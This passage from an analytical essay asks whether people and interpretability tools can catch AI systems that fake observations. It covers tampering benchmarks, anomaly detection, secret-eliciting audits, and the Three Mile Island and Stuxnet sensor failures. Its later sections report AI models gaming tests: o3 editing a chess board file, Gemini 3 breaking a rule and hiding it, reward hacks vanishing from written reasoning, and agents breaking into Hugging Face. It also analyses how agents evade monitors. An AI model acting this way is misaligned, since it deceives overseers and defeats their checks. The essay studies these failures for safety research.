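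*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later found a similar pattern by a different method. RLHF increased the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. It also increased all four misleading habits that the researchers measured: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and *paltering*, which means using true statements to create a false impression. On questions about politics, weasel words rose by about 9.8% and paltering by 4.1%. This supports the idea that training for satisfaction can make language more misleading. But the study doesn't replicate the increase in false approvals, because the researchers counted misleading language and didn't measure how many readers came to believe something false.

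### Can AI help reviewers?

The reviewers in Wen's experiment had no AI assistance. Researchers have proposed several kinds, such as models that write critiques, generate tests or break a task into parts. Wen and colleagues note that most of this work hadn't been tested on misleading errors. They name one exception, a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues in which a language model wrote critiques for human evaluators.

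The most relevant experiment used the same collection of reading passages. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two AI models argue for opposite answers in front of a person who couldn't read the passage. People chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. They chose it more often when the researchers optimised the debaters to be more persuasive.

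That seems to contradict Wen's result, in which models that became more persuasive made people's judgments less accurate. But Khan's judges heard from both sides. A debater could point out that its opponent had quoted selectively, and becoming more persuasive helped the side with the truth more than the other. Khan's judges also had no strict time limit, so the two experiments don't show how much of their lost accuracy Wen's reviewers would have regained from a debate.

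Debate may also be harder to use for predicted video. In the reading task, both debaters have the passage, which settles the question. In the vault, a second AI system could say that the diamond on the screen is glass, but the reviewer would need a way to check that claim. If the only evidence is the same video, the reviewer has to decide which system to trust.

Replacing human reviewers with AI also has problems. Yin and colleagues tried using a model that processes images and text to reward their robot policies, and found that its false verdicts often made training unstable. An AI scorer trained on people's verdicts may also miss the same things those people miss.

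### Comparing the two kinds of experiment

The false approval rates are not directly comparable, because the tasks and conditions differed. Reviewers approved 18% of the failures in Ctrl-World's videos and 65% of the wrong answers from one of the trained reading models, a difference of 47 points. But reviewers had already approved 41% of that model's wrong answers before it was trained, so almost half of the difference comes from the task and conditions rather than from optimisation.

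The change within Wen's experiment is a better guide because the kinds of task and reviewer were the same before and after training. Training multiplied the false approval rate by about 1.5 to 1.6 in all three settings. Chandna's attempt to replicate this failed, so it is uncertain whether ordinary training would have the same effect. The robot video studies provide no comparable figure because none of them compared reviewers' accuracy before and after training a policy on their approval.

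Time pressure probably made the reading task much harder. A passage of 5,000 tokens is nearly 4,000 words, which takes most people about 15 minutes to read. Reviewers had three minutes, so they had to skim, and a well-chosen quotation could easily mislead them. They could have watched an eight-second robot video twenty times in that time. More time might reduce the effect of training in the reading task, but it wouldn't have helped the people watching OpenAI's robot hand, who lacked depth information.

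Text and video also give a model different ways to mislead. In a written answer, the model can argue that the answer is right, using a confident tone and invented sources. In a robot video, the policy can influence the picture only by moving things. But people can check a quotation against the passage, whereas a video gives them no way to check facts outside the camera's view.

The mistakes can also come from different sources. A reviewer who approves a wrong program has made a mistake, because the program itself is what they are judging. With a predicted video, the reviewer may judge what it shows correctly while the predictor is wrong about what would happen. A planner that searches for videos people like can exploit weaknesses in the reviewer, the predictor and the reward model at the same time. None of these experiments tested that combination with human reviewers.

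Such a test would not be hard to build. Researchers could use one robot, one predictor and one group of reviewers, and generate some plans without using the reviewers' scores and others by searching for high scores. The reviewers would judge both kinds without knowing which was which, and the robot or a simulator would then carry out every plan. Showing other reviewers the real recordings would separate the predictor's mistakes from human misreading. If reviewers approve 18% of the failed plans generated without their scores, researchers would need about 200 failed plans of each kind to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 30% among those found by searching. The total of about 400 is nearly three times the 144 failures in the DreamTrue test.

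## Tests of tools that look behind the observations

The people in these experiments could judge only what they saw. A tool that reads a predictor's latent knowledge could warn a reviewer who sees nothing wrong. Researchers have tested such tools mostly on language models, where they can plant a secret or write a fake and then check whether the tool finds it.

### A vault written in Python

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first direct test. In each of its four datasets, several measurements serve as a proxy for one outcome. Each dataset has a *trusted* set of easy cases, in which every measurement is right, and an *untrusted* set of harder cases, in which the measurements may be wrong and the detector is not given the true outcomes. The detector must distinguish real successes from fake ones among cases where every measurement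 indicates success.

One dataset turns the SmartVault into short Python programs. The vault is a list that initially contains a diamond. A protector and a robber each run a few lines of code, and then three measurements check the vault's maximum shine, its maximum hardness and whether its printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one fake success, the protector adds a rock as hard as a diamond and rewrites two of the vault's functions so that it always reports the right shine and prints the word "Diamond". The robber then takes the real diamond, but all three measurements still indicate that it is there. In one real success, the protector adds a piece of shiny glass, and the robber takes the glass instead of the diamond.

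The researchers first trained a small language model to read the programs and predict the measurements. Their most successful detector was a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. They trained it to tell trusted cases from untrusted cases in which the measurements contradict each other, such as when the shine is right but the hardness is wrong. Contradictions suggest that someone tried to tamper and only partly succeeded. The researchers hoped that successful tampering would look similar inside the model, so the probe would also detect it when all three measurements agree.

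*Dirtiness probing* trains a probe to tell trusted successes from untrusted ones, on the guess that fakes will look the least like the trusted kind. *Exclusion fine-tuning* retrains the model to try to break the link between signs of tampering and its overall verdict. This method did fairly well on the diamond data, but a simpler version did equally well, so the researchers doubt that it works for the reason they had in mind.

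They measure a detector by how often it gives a real success a higher score $s$ than a fake one:

$$\Pr\big[s(x_{\text{real}}) > s(x_{\text{fake}})\big].$$

Guessing gives 50%. For a ceiling, they trained a probe on the true outcomes, which a real owner wouldn't have.

| Dataset | A fake success | How the detectors did |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | The diamond is gone but all three measurements report it | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
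| Generated stories | An AI in a story forges evidence that it has met a profit target | The tampering probe did best, and two other probes also beat the baselines |
| Text properties | An edited text seems to show that a condition was met, but other edits caused the resemblance | The tampering probe beat the baselines but stayed well below the ceiling |
| Function correctness | A wrong program passes all its tests | No method beat the simplest baselines |

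The paper contradicts itself about the first two datasets. Its results section reports that no method came close to the ceiling, but its discussion says the best methods almost matched it. On the other two datasets, the gap to the ceiling was clearly large. Those datasets also lack failed tampering attempts that leave strong evidence, so the tampering probe had little to learn from.

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) ran tests on the diamonds and the stories again in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. The tampering probe was still the best method, scoring 98.5% on the diamonds (originally 95%) and 96.1% on the stories (originally 86%). They suspect the scores improved because the underlying model was trained slightly differently, and they caution against comparing the two sets of results directly.

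Even with these scores, an owner has to choose between accepting more fakes and rejecting more real successes. If the values the detector assigns to real and fake successes follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold strict enough to let through only 1% of fakes also rejects half of the real successes at a score of 95%, and 23% of them at 98.5%.

The tampering probe also depends on examples of clumsy tampering, which training may eliminate. Roger and colleagues point out that a system trained to produce good measurements has an incentive to avoid contradictions. Its data could then consist almost entirely of real successes and perfect fakes. The researchers suggest that people could stage partial tampering to give the probe examples to learn from.

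ACE, the method that Daniels and colleagues propose, avoids this problem because it doesn't use the untrusted measurements. It trains two classifiers to answer correctly on trusted cases, then pushes them to disagree confidently on the untrusted cases where they already disagree most. Ideally, one classifier then tracks the measurements and the other tracks the diamond. ACE nearly matched the best method on the diamonds and clearly beat the simple baselines on the stories. But developers have to assume a minimum rate of disagreement. Daniels and colleagues assumed 10%, about the real share of fakes. The classifiers can also learn to disagree about something irrelevant.

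Thieves who attack the sensors cause a separate difficulty for methods based on signs of tampering. The vault's system may fend off the attack, or the attack may succeed and make the readings false. In both cases, a failure would have left contradictory readings. Roger and colleagues warn that such a method therefore can't tell the two cases apart, although the first is what the owner wants.

### Looking for unusual reasons

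A detector could also look for any unusual internal activity, without needing examples of tampering. This is a rough version of the Alignment Research Center's proposal to flag a predicted diamond that appears for an abnormal reason. The research group EleutherAI tested this approach in Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*.

Researchers trained two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained a name like Alice and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name like Bob. The detectors learned only from easy questions with Alice-type names, then had to pick out the Bob-type cases among hard questions with names they hadn't seen. An earlier version of the test used only two names and was easier on most tasks, probably because the detectors could recognise "Alice".

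The simplest detectors measure how far the internal activity $x$ lies from the activity on trusted questions. If the trusted activity has mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the *Mahalanobis distance* is

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}.$$

One detector counts a deviation as large if trusted questions rarely vary in that direction. More sophisticated detectors used *attribution patching*, which estimates how much the answer would change if one altered particular parts of the network. This is closer to examining why the network gave an answer.

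The table gives the average score across detectors for seven of the ten tasks. Guessing again gives 50%.

| Task | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 96% | 97% |
| Addition | 86% | 93% |
| City populations | 91% | 49% |
| Which hemisphere a city is in | 80% | 52% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 74% | 53% |
| Science questions | 52% | 42% |
| Whether a text is positive or negative | 49% | 53% |

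Some detectors were perfect on arithmetic, but no detector worked across all models and tasks. Llama never properly learned the Bob behaviour on the hemisphere, sentence and science tasks, so its low detection scores there are unsurprising. But detection was also poor on city populations and on positive and negative texts, where Llama did learn the behaviour.

Attribution detectors, which look for the reasons behind a model's output, had little or no advantage over detectors that used only the model's activity. With Mistral, one of the better attribution detectors scored 85.0% on average, and the matching activity-only detector scored 84.6%. With Llama, the figures were 73.0% and 76.2%. EleutherAI had reported earlier that its mechanistic methods did not consistently beat such baselines. In a later update, it called the Llama results "discouraging" because a model could evidently develop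 important abnormal behaviour that these methods would miss, and it gave the work a lower priority.

The detectors that worked may have recognised Bob's way of answering more than his mistakes. With Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector scored 83% on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer and 79% where their answers differ. This is partly a success by ARC's standard, which counts a right answer given for an abnormal reason as an anomaly. It is a mixed result for the vault's owner, because a clever new defence also keeps the diamond on screen for an unusual reason, so the detector might flag it too. The scores also don't show how hard it is to set an alarm, because they compare hard questions only with other hard questions. A threshold chosen on easy questions might flag nearly all the hard ones, including Alice's.

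### Secrets that a language model keeps

The quirky models show their abnormal behaviour in their answers. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) studied models trained to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without saying it. Another followed instructions hidden in an encoded string and refused to reveal them. A third gave advice suited to one gender but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. For each model, a smaller language model acted as an auditor and used various tools to try to guess the secret.

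Training on a narrow set of examples can leave traces in a model's internal activity that make tools look more effective than they are. So when training the word and gender models, the researchers mixed in ten times as many samples of unrelated conversation. Tools that read internal activity, including sparse autoencoders, still improved the auditor's guesses, but the most effective tools didn't look inside the model. One started the model's reply with words such as "My secret is" and let the model finish it. Another had the model write the user's side of the conversation, where its training to keep the secret might not apply.

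These results are encouraging for auditing chatbots but less so for the vault, whose predictor outputs camera frames and so can't be made to finish a sentence. Only the tools that read internal activity could be used on it directly, and those were less effective than the others.

A later readout borrows a method from criminal investigations. In the Concealed Information Test, an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger reaction to the true one. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, does this with multiple-choice questions. Let $x_{q,j}$ be the model's internal activity at the end of option $j$ of question $q$. On a set $K$ of questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything, Dingeto averages the difference between the correct option and the wrong ones:

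$$w = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{q \in K}\big(x_{q,\text{correct}} - \bar{x}_{q,\text{wrong}}\big).$$

For a new question, the readout picks the option whose activity points furthest along $w$.

When a prompt told eight models to contradict what they knew, the readout recovered the concealed answer 70% to 87% of the time. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, and on questions the models didn't know, the readout scored between 28% and 40%. It recovered 85% of the answers that one model had been trained to hide. When Dingeto used *unlearning* methods, which try to remove knowledge from a model, the readout's accuracy fell to about its level on questions the model had never known. The readout can therefore help distinguish a model that is hiding an answer from one that can no longer produce it.

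The same readout can flag that a model is hiding something, by comparing the option the model seems to recognise with the one it gives. On two models that other researchers had built, this comparison distinguished answers the model was hiding from answers it didn't know, with scores of 89% and 85%. Clues from outward behaviour alone scored 85% on the first model and 86% on the second. Combining both kinds of evidence raised the scores to 93% and 90%.

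Dingeto also checked whether the model uses what the readout finds. Adding the direction $w$ to the activity at a wrong option made one model choose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions of the same size. Adding the direction for the option's letter had no effect. This is good evidence that $w$ helps produce the model's answer rather than merely reflecting it. However, Dingeto warns that a model trained to hide its recognition can defeat the readout.

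The questions came from exams and quizzes with accepted answers. What well-informed people believe about such questions is almost always true, so the readout could be tracking either the truth or their beliefs.

### Turning internal activity into text

Dingeto's readout requires a list of candidate answers or a way to generate one. The autoencoder of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoids this requirement by describing internal activity in ordinary sentences. Its training rewards descriptions that help reconstruct the activity and doesn't directly reward them for being readable or true, although they did become more informative during training.

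Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had given a hidden motivation. The motivation caused dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe, and an AI auditor had to identify it without access to the training data that had produced it. The auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the autoencoder and in less than 3% without it, even when it had other tools for reading the model's internal activity. The autoencoder was a large improvement, but the auditor still failed in most attempts.

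The descriptions also suggested that Claude often suspected it was being tested without saying so. They showed signs of this suspicion on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations. In a test of whether Claude would do something destructive while writing code, they showed signs of it 16% of the time, though Claude never voiced a suspicion.

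Nobody knows the true rates, so these findings can't be scored the way Roger and colleagues scored their detectors. The low figure for real conversations makes it less likely that the tool reports suspicion everywhere, whether or not it is there. But test problems look like tests, and the model that writes the descriptions might detect this and add the suspicion itself. Anthropic acknowledges that the descriptions can be wrong. Some mention details that never appeared in the text, such as a white jacket. Anthropic's researchers look for recurring themes instead of trusting single statements, and they try to confirm important findings by other methods. The tool also takes a lot of compute, since it writes hundreds of tokens for each piece of activity it describes.

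Anthropic uses the autoencoder anyway, including in its pre-release safety audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it is becoming more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read a model's internal activity. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their output may reveal less. The tools are also improving. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates* preliminary results from a simpler readout that is better than its predecessors at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

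### What changes when a planner searches

In all these tests, the researchers decided what the model would hide or how someone would tamper. Roger and colleagues wrote the tricks for the diamond programs by hand, and no system searched for tricks that their detectors would miss. They call this a main limitation of their work.

Some evidence suggests that the detectors can cope with new tricks. Roger and colleagues left out a quarter of the harder actions when they trained the detectors, and the detectors did about as well on programs that used the omitted actions. But the same people had written the omitted actions and the training actions in the same style. The researchers also disguised the programs by replacing Python's keywords and symbols with random letters. This barely changed the results, which suggests that the model relied mostly on patterns in the dataset rather than an understanding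 of Python. A planner's new forgery might not follow those patterns.

If the owner rejects every plan that a probe flags and lets the planner keep searching, the probe only delays forgeries, as a careful reviewer does. If the probe misses 5% of forgeries, the planner needs about 20 times as much search to find one that passes. In the bell-curve example, a probe with a 95% ranking score, set to miss 5% of forgeries, would also reject a quarter of the honest successes. The owner could instead keep the probe out of the planner's score and use it only for a final check, as Maxwell suggested for spare sensors.

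The round-trip check worked inside a search, but it compares a forecast with the plan's actions and does not examine what the predictor represents. None of the readouts has been tested inside a search. They have worked on models that process text, but it is uncertain how easily anyone could find a fact like "the diamond is glass" in a network that predicts video.

### Telling knowledge from a guess about people

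Even a detector with a perfect score on the diamond data might not be reading whether the diamond is there. It could be reading signs of tampering, or working out what a careful person would conclude. These come apart in some cases:

| What happened | Reads the diamond | Reads what people would conclude | Reads signs of tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is there and nobody tampered | Safe | Safe | No alarm |
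| Someone tampered, the diamond is gone and people are fooled | **Gone** | Safe | Alarm |
| Someone tampered needlessly and the diamond is there | Safe | Safe | **Alarm** |
| The diamond is there but people wrongly think it is gone | Safe | **Gone** | No alarm |

Roger and colleagues test only the first two kinds of case. They removed programs in which the diamond was safe but a measurement would have reported it present even if it were gone, because a detector would discourage tampering whether it had learned to detect the diamond or the tampering. That is reasonable for their purpose, but we can't tell from the scores which of the two a detector has learned.

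The diamond programs also can't rule out that a tool is guessing what people would think, because a patient programmer could read the code and see the robber take the diamond. In the stories, the "truth" is GPT-4's answer to a direct question. Roger and colleagues expect that asking a language model directly would solve at least some of their datasets. In harder cases, they expect the model to answer with what humans think about the diamond, since human text doesn't contain answers to such questions that humans couldn't have worked out.

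A convincing result would need cases where the predictor has learned something from its observations that people can't see even when they look carefully. For example, a simulated glass copy could bend light slightly differently from a diamond. The predictor would have to represent the difference to get the pixels right, while reviewers with plenty of time would still call the copy a diamond. The researchers would train the readout only on obvious cases, such as an empty pedestal, and use the simulator's record of the truth only in the final test.

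If the readout then reported the copy as a fake, it couldn't just be predicting what people would think. The test should also include real diamonds that strange lighting makes people mistake for glass, since a readout that only detected oddities would label those fake too. The researchers could also alter the predictor's internal activity, as Dingeto did, to swap glass for diamond without changing anything a person would notice on screen. A readout that tracks the real object should change its answer after that swap, but not after a change only to what people would believe.

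A copy that produced identical pixels would be harder to detect, because the readout might have to find the evidence in the calculations about the swap itself.

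## Recorded cases from control rooms and deployed AI

Researchers can look up whether the diamond in a simulated vault is real, but people at a power station or in an office usually learn the truth later, when something breaks or an investigator goes through the records. Some investigations establish in detail what was true, what the people in charge saw and what they concluded from it. Two of the clearest concern nuclear sites and involve no AI.

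### The valve at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, pressure rose in the cooling system of a reactor at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. The valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open, and cooling water poured out as steam.

According to the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, control room instruments indicated that the valve was closed. The President's Commission on the accident found that the indicator light showed only that the control system had sent a signal to close the valve. The light would have looked the same if the valve had closed.

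This means that the light carried no information about whether the valve had stuck. Once the signal had gone out,

$$P(\text{light off} \mid \text{stuck}) = P(\text{light off} \mid \text{closed}) = 1,$$

so by Bayes' rule, looking at the light should not have changed anyone's estimate. An operator who thought that such valves stick one time in 50 (an invented figure) should have thought so afterwards too. The operators instead relied on the light and believed that the valve had closed.

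Other instruments did respond to the leak. The pipe leading away from the valve was hot, as it would be with steam flowing through it. But the operators were used to high readings there, which they attributed to a small leak from before the accident. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a stuck valve always makes the pipe hot and that the pipe has a 10% chance of being hot otherwise. A hot pipe then raises the probability of a stuck valve from 2% to 17%. If an old leak keeps the pipe hot 90% of the time even without a stuck valve, the probability rises only to 2.2%.

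The staff also misjudged the water level. They could see a high level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor, but had no instrument for the level in the reactor itself. They assumed that water covered the core and cut back the pumps that were adding more.

The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, according to TMIA's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, a local watchdog group's copy of the Commission's account. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons escaped through the valve and another outlet, more than a third of the cooling system's capacity. The operators stopped the loss through the valve by closing a backup valve. One operator testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested this. On another occasion, the same operator testified that the crew could think of nothing else to try. Part of the core had melted by the end of the accident.

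Nobody tried to deceive the operators, but the light did not show the decisive fact, and looking at it more carefully would not have revealed it. The control room as a whole contained enough evidence to make a competent person suspect the valve, so the operators also misread what they had. The Commission blamed this partly on training that had left them unprepared.

### The screens at Natanz

The plant at Natanz in Iran enriches uranium in thousands of fragile, fast-spinning centrifuges. Malicious software called Stuxnet was designed to damage them while the control system displayed normal readings. The industrial-security analyst Ralph Langner examined the code and compared it with public information about the plant. His report *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes two versions of Stuxnet that produced false readings in different ways.

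The earlier version of Stuxnet recorded 21 seconds of genuine readings and played them back in a loop during an attack. The operators' screens showed the recording, and any automatic alarm that used the same data would have received it too. The security company Symantec concluded that the playback was meant to keep operators from noticing that anything was wrong.

Langner says many accounts of Stuxnet mistakenly attribute this playback to the later version too. In that version, the stored figures for centrifuge speed stopped updating, so a screen would have kept showing the last normal value. Centrifuges normally run at a constant speed, so an operator would expect the number to stay the same. Langner isn't certain that anyone at Natanz had a screen that displayed the speed.

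Both versions were sensor tampering, so an operator could have read the screen perfectly and still concluded that all was well.

The deception lasted much longer than the one at Three Mile Island. Symantec estimates that the early version operated between 2007 and 2009, and found signs that it or something older was running as early as 2005. Someone submitted a sample to VirusTotal, a shared virus-scanning service, in 2007, but no antivirus company understood what it was. In 2010 a Belarusian company, VirusBlokAda, found the later version, which spread more aggressively and behaved more strangely on ordinary computers. Langner thinks the early version might never have been discovered without the later one.

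It is less clear how much damage Stuxnet did. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, used inspectors' reports to infer that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. The plant had 8,692 installed at its peak, and officials close to the inspectors put the normal failure rate at up to 10% a year, so a plant of this size would normally lose up to about 220 in three months.

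Faulty manufacturing could also explain the losses, though Albright and colleagues note that it wouldn't explain why the machines ran for so long before failing. Iran's president said that software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges, while the head of its atomic agency said that staff had caught the virus before it did any harm. The plant's output of enriched uranium even rose during those months. Albright and colleagues call Stuxnet a reasonable explanation but say that questions remain, and Langner agrees that something else could have caused the plant's problems in 2009.

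### How each error could come to light

At Three Mile Island, instrument panels a few steps away held evidence that the indicator light was misleading. Some of those instruments were misleading too, but nobody had made them agree with each other, so a person who checked enough of them had a fair chance of finding a contradiction. A supervisor who had just arrived, and had not been committed to the wrong explanation for two hours, had a better chance.

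Checking the screens again at Natanz would have shown the same normal values. The evidence that contradicted them was in places the attackers hadn't covered. Langner thinks experienced staff could eventually have heard the later attack if they had taken off their ear protection in the centrifuge hall. The attackers had left the sound alone, so, like the spare microphones Maxwell proposed for the vault, it could have exposed them if anyone had been checking it.

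The broken centrifuges were also evidence of sabotage, but staff at Natanz were used to centrifuges breaking. The control system showed a failed centrifuge as a grey dot, and grey dots appeared even in official press photographs. A new failure was therefore weak evidence of sabotage, for the same reason that a hot pipe was weak evidence of a stuck valve.

This was bad luck at Three Mile Island, but the attackers at Natanz may have counted on it. Langner infers from the code that they deliberately avoided a sudden mass failure, which Iranian engineers could have traced fairly easily, and probably meant to make the machines wear out early instead. If he is right, they were manipulating the physical evidence as well as what the screens showed. An owner who adds sensors to a vault should therefore ask what each one would record if someone were trying to make the damage look ordinary.

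A predictor that had learned to forecast the operators' displays could have been accurate in both control rooms. As with the fake diamond, comparing its forecast with the recording would not have revealed either error.

### Chess wins against an unbeatable engine

People increasingly judge AI agents by records that the agents produce or can change, such as logs, saved files and written summaries. An agent's statement that it ran a command doesn't by itself show what the command did, just as the light at Three Mile Island didn't show whether the valve had closed. In some recorded cases, agents also changed the result or left something out of the summary. Neither agent in the two cases described here was working for a customer. Researchers ran both, which is why the records are detailed enough to examine.

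Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, told language models to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine the models can't beat. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) gives the figures from the experiment's August 2025 version, which replaced those in early press reports. OpenAI's o3 hacked the game's environment in 88% of its runs and edited the file that stored the board. It never won a normal game. An older model, o1-preview, attempted hacks in 36% of 123 runs.

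Anyone who saw only the final results would have been wrong about every game o3 appeared to win by playing well. This matches ARC's expectation that faking becomes attractive when an agent can't succeed honestly. The researchers deliberately made honest success unachievable, so the 88% is a poor guide to what o3 would do with a task it could manage.

The edits don't establish that o3 was trying to deceive anybody. It was told to win, and it found a way to produce a win. It's also unclear whether o3 falsified an observation, because the computer game had no board apart from the file o3 edited. In a physical game filmed by a camera, moving a piece illegally and doctoring the picture would be separate acts, but here a single edit changed both the position and the evidence of how the game had gone.

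### An answer that left out a broken rule

Concealment is easier to see in *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?*, which reports on an agent from an official tutorial by Google and Kaggle, Google's data-science site. The agent appeared to work. When one of its tools returned something unexpected during a run, Gemini 3, the model behind the agent, broke an explicit rule in its instructions, though nobody had attacked it or tried to trick it.

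The agent's answer concealed the violation, so a user would reasonably have concluded that the agent had followed its instructions. The researchers discovered the violation by reading the agent's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. There the agent identified the rule, noted that it was permitted to refuse, and went ahead anyway. It also wrote about concealing what it had done and about what an evaluator could observe, and it produced plausible justifications.

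The answer alone could have been an honest mistake by a model that had overlooked or misunderstood the rule. The written reasoning makes an oversight very unlikely, because the model had stated the rule correctly, but it is weaker evidence about motive. The researchers class the behaviour as "scheming-lite", a term for behaviour *consistent with* knowingly pursuing bad goals or deliberately exploiting a reward. In the discussion of *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?*, they treat the reasoning as a sign of what the model is capable of and a basis for hypotheses about why it acted as it did. That seems about right, because a model can write a justification that played no part in its decision, and its training data includes many stories about machines that hide things.

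Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, also points out that a later model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the relevant benchmark didn't exist yet. A clean chain of thought is therefore weaker evidence of innocence than an incriminating one is of guilt, though this doesn't show that any Gemini model has disguised its reasoning in practice.

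### A penalty on the reasoning

Training can unintentionally remove this evidence. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The figures appear in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng quotes. Although the report is about Gemini 4 Argon, the run was a small, earlier one that was "not part of any production model".

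The shortcuts were *reward hacks*, ways of getting a good score without doing the task properly. Over the course of training, features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions, while words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. Someone monitoring those words would have concluded that the problem was going away. The share of hacks with no mention in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

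These percentages have different bases, so the table converts them to counts. It assumes that the number of hacks rose in proportion to the suspicious features, which is only approximately what Google measured.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking words in the reasoning (start = 100) | 100 | 39 |
| Hacks (start = 100) | 100 | 126 |
| Hacks that the reasoning mentions | 89 | 80 |
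| Hacks that the reasoning doesn't mention | 11 | 46 |

On this estimate, the model mentioned nearly as many hacks as before but used far fewer of the telltale words, while unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. Anyone who measured hacking by the word count would have underestimated the final level by a factor of about three.

Google compared this with a similar run in which the training signal no longer depended on the model's thoughts. The frequency of hacking words stayed roughly constant in that run, which is decent evidence that the penalty caused the fall in the first run. But the comparison covers only two small runs, and it concerns the model's wording, not the number of hacks.

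The figures don't show what happened inside the model when its reasoning didn't mention the shortcut. The model may have represented the shortcut as a shortcut and left that out, or it may have learned to take the shortcut by habit, with nothing to write down. Training would favour either one, because both avoid the penalty, and a person who reads only the reasoning can't tell them apart. Google cites the run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

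Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, gives a general account of the incentive. An agent earns reward for completing a task and loses some whenever an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a rule. In a simple version, let a shortcut earn $g$, let an honest attempt earn $h$ on average, and let the monitor catch the shortcut with probability $d$ and deduct $c$. Training favours the shortcut when

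$$g - d\,c > h.$$

Suppose, using invented values, that a shortcut earns $g = 1$, honest work earns $h = 0.3$, and the penalty for a caught shortcut is $c = 3$. If the agent announces the shortcut in its reasoning and the monitor catches it 90% of the time, the shortcut earns −1.7 on average, much worse than honest work. If the agent doesn't mention it and the monitor catches it only 20% of the time, it earns 0.4 on average, slightly better than honest work, so the penalty rules out only the shortcut that people could see in the agent's reasoning.

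Raising the deduction to 4 would make honesty score higher again, since the unmentioned shortcut would then earn only 0.2. But if the agent got better at avoiding the monitor and $d$ fell to 5%, the deduction would have to exceed 14. Baum worries that more training can improve evasion in this way, making a system less safe the longer it trains. Baum thinks better monitors help but still leave developers in a contest where even one loss might be unacceptable.

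Baum wrote the analysis in response to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Baum explains how training could produce an agent that understands a safety rule but treats it as an obstacle, though the analysis doesn't establish that this is why those agents acted as they did. Baum also argues that rewards can favour *motivated reasoning*, in which an agent reasons towards whichever conclusion is rewarded, even if nobody scores the reasoning itself. That would fit the plausible justifications in Gemini 3's chain of thought, though nobody has traced them to a particular reward.

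### Cases that nobody has discovered

Somebody had to discover each of these cases, and some kinds of error are easier to discover than others. For illustration, suppose that 100 false records arise by accident and 100 by design, and that people eventually discover 90 of the accidents and 10 of the deceptions. Deception would then make up half of all the false records but only a tenth of the known ones.

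The lengths of known cases are misleading for the same reason. A deception that is still working has no recorded end, so it can't appear in a list of how long deceptions last. The early version of Stuxnet nearly went unrecorded, even though antivirus companies had access to a sample for years.

Google's figures are less exposed to this problem because Google measured a whole training run instead of relying on cases that became public scandals. But when the reasoning didn't mention a hack, a person or program still had to recognise it from the solution, so a hack that left no trace in either would be missing from both the 11.2% and the 36.4%.

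The Natanz attackers were people who knew the plant in great detail and had chosen in advance to deceive its staff. Their success shows that a well-informed adversary can keep a control room's readings normal for a long time, but it doesn't show what an AI planner would do. Whether an AI planner searching for plans that win approval would arrive at the same trick depends on which plans it can propose and how they score, as it did for OpenAI's robot hand.

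Finally, all of these people were looking at records of past or current events, so they could test what they saw in ways that a reviewer of predictions can't. An operator can walk over to a pipe, close a backup valve and see whether the pressure recovers, whereas a reviewer of a forecast can only ask the same predictor for more forecasts of whatever sensors it has learned to predict. But the reviewer can still say no before anything has broken.
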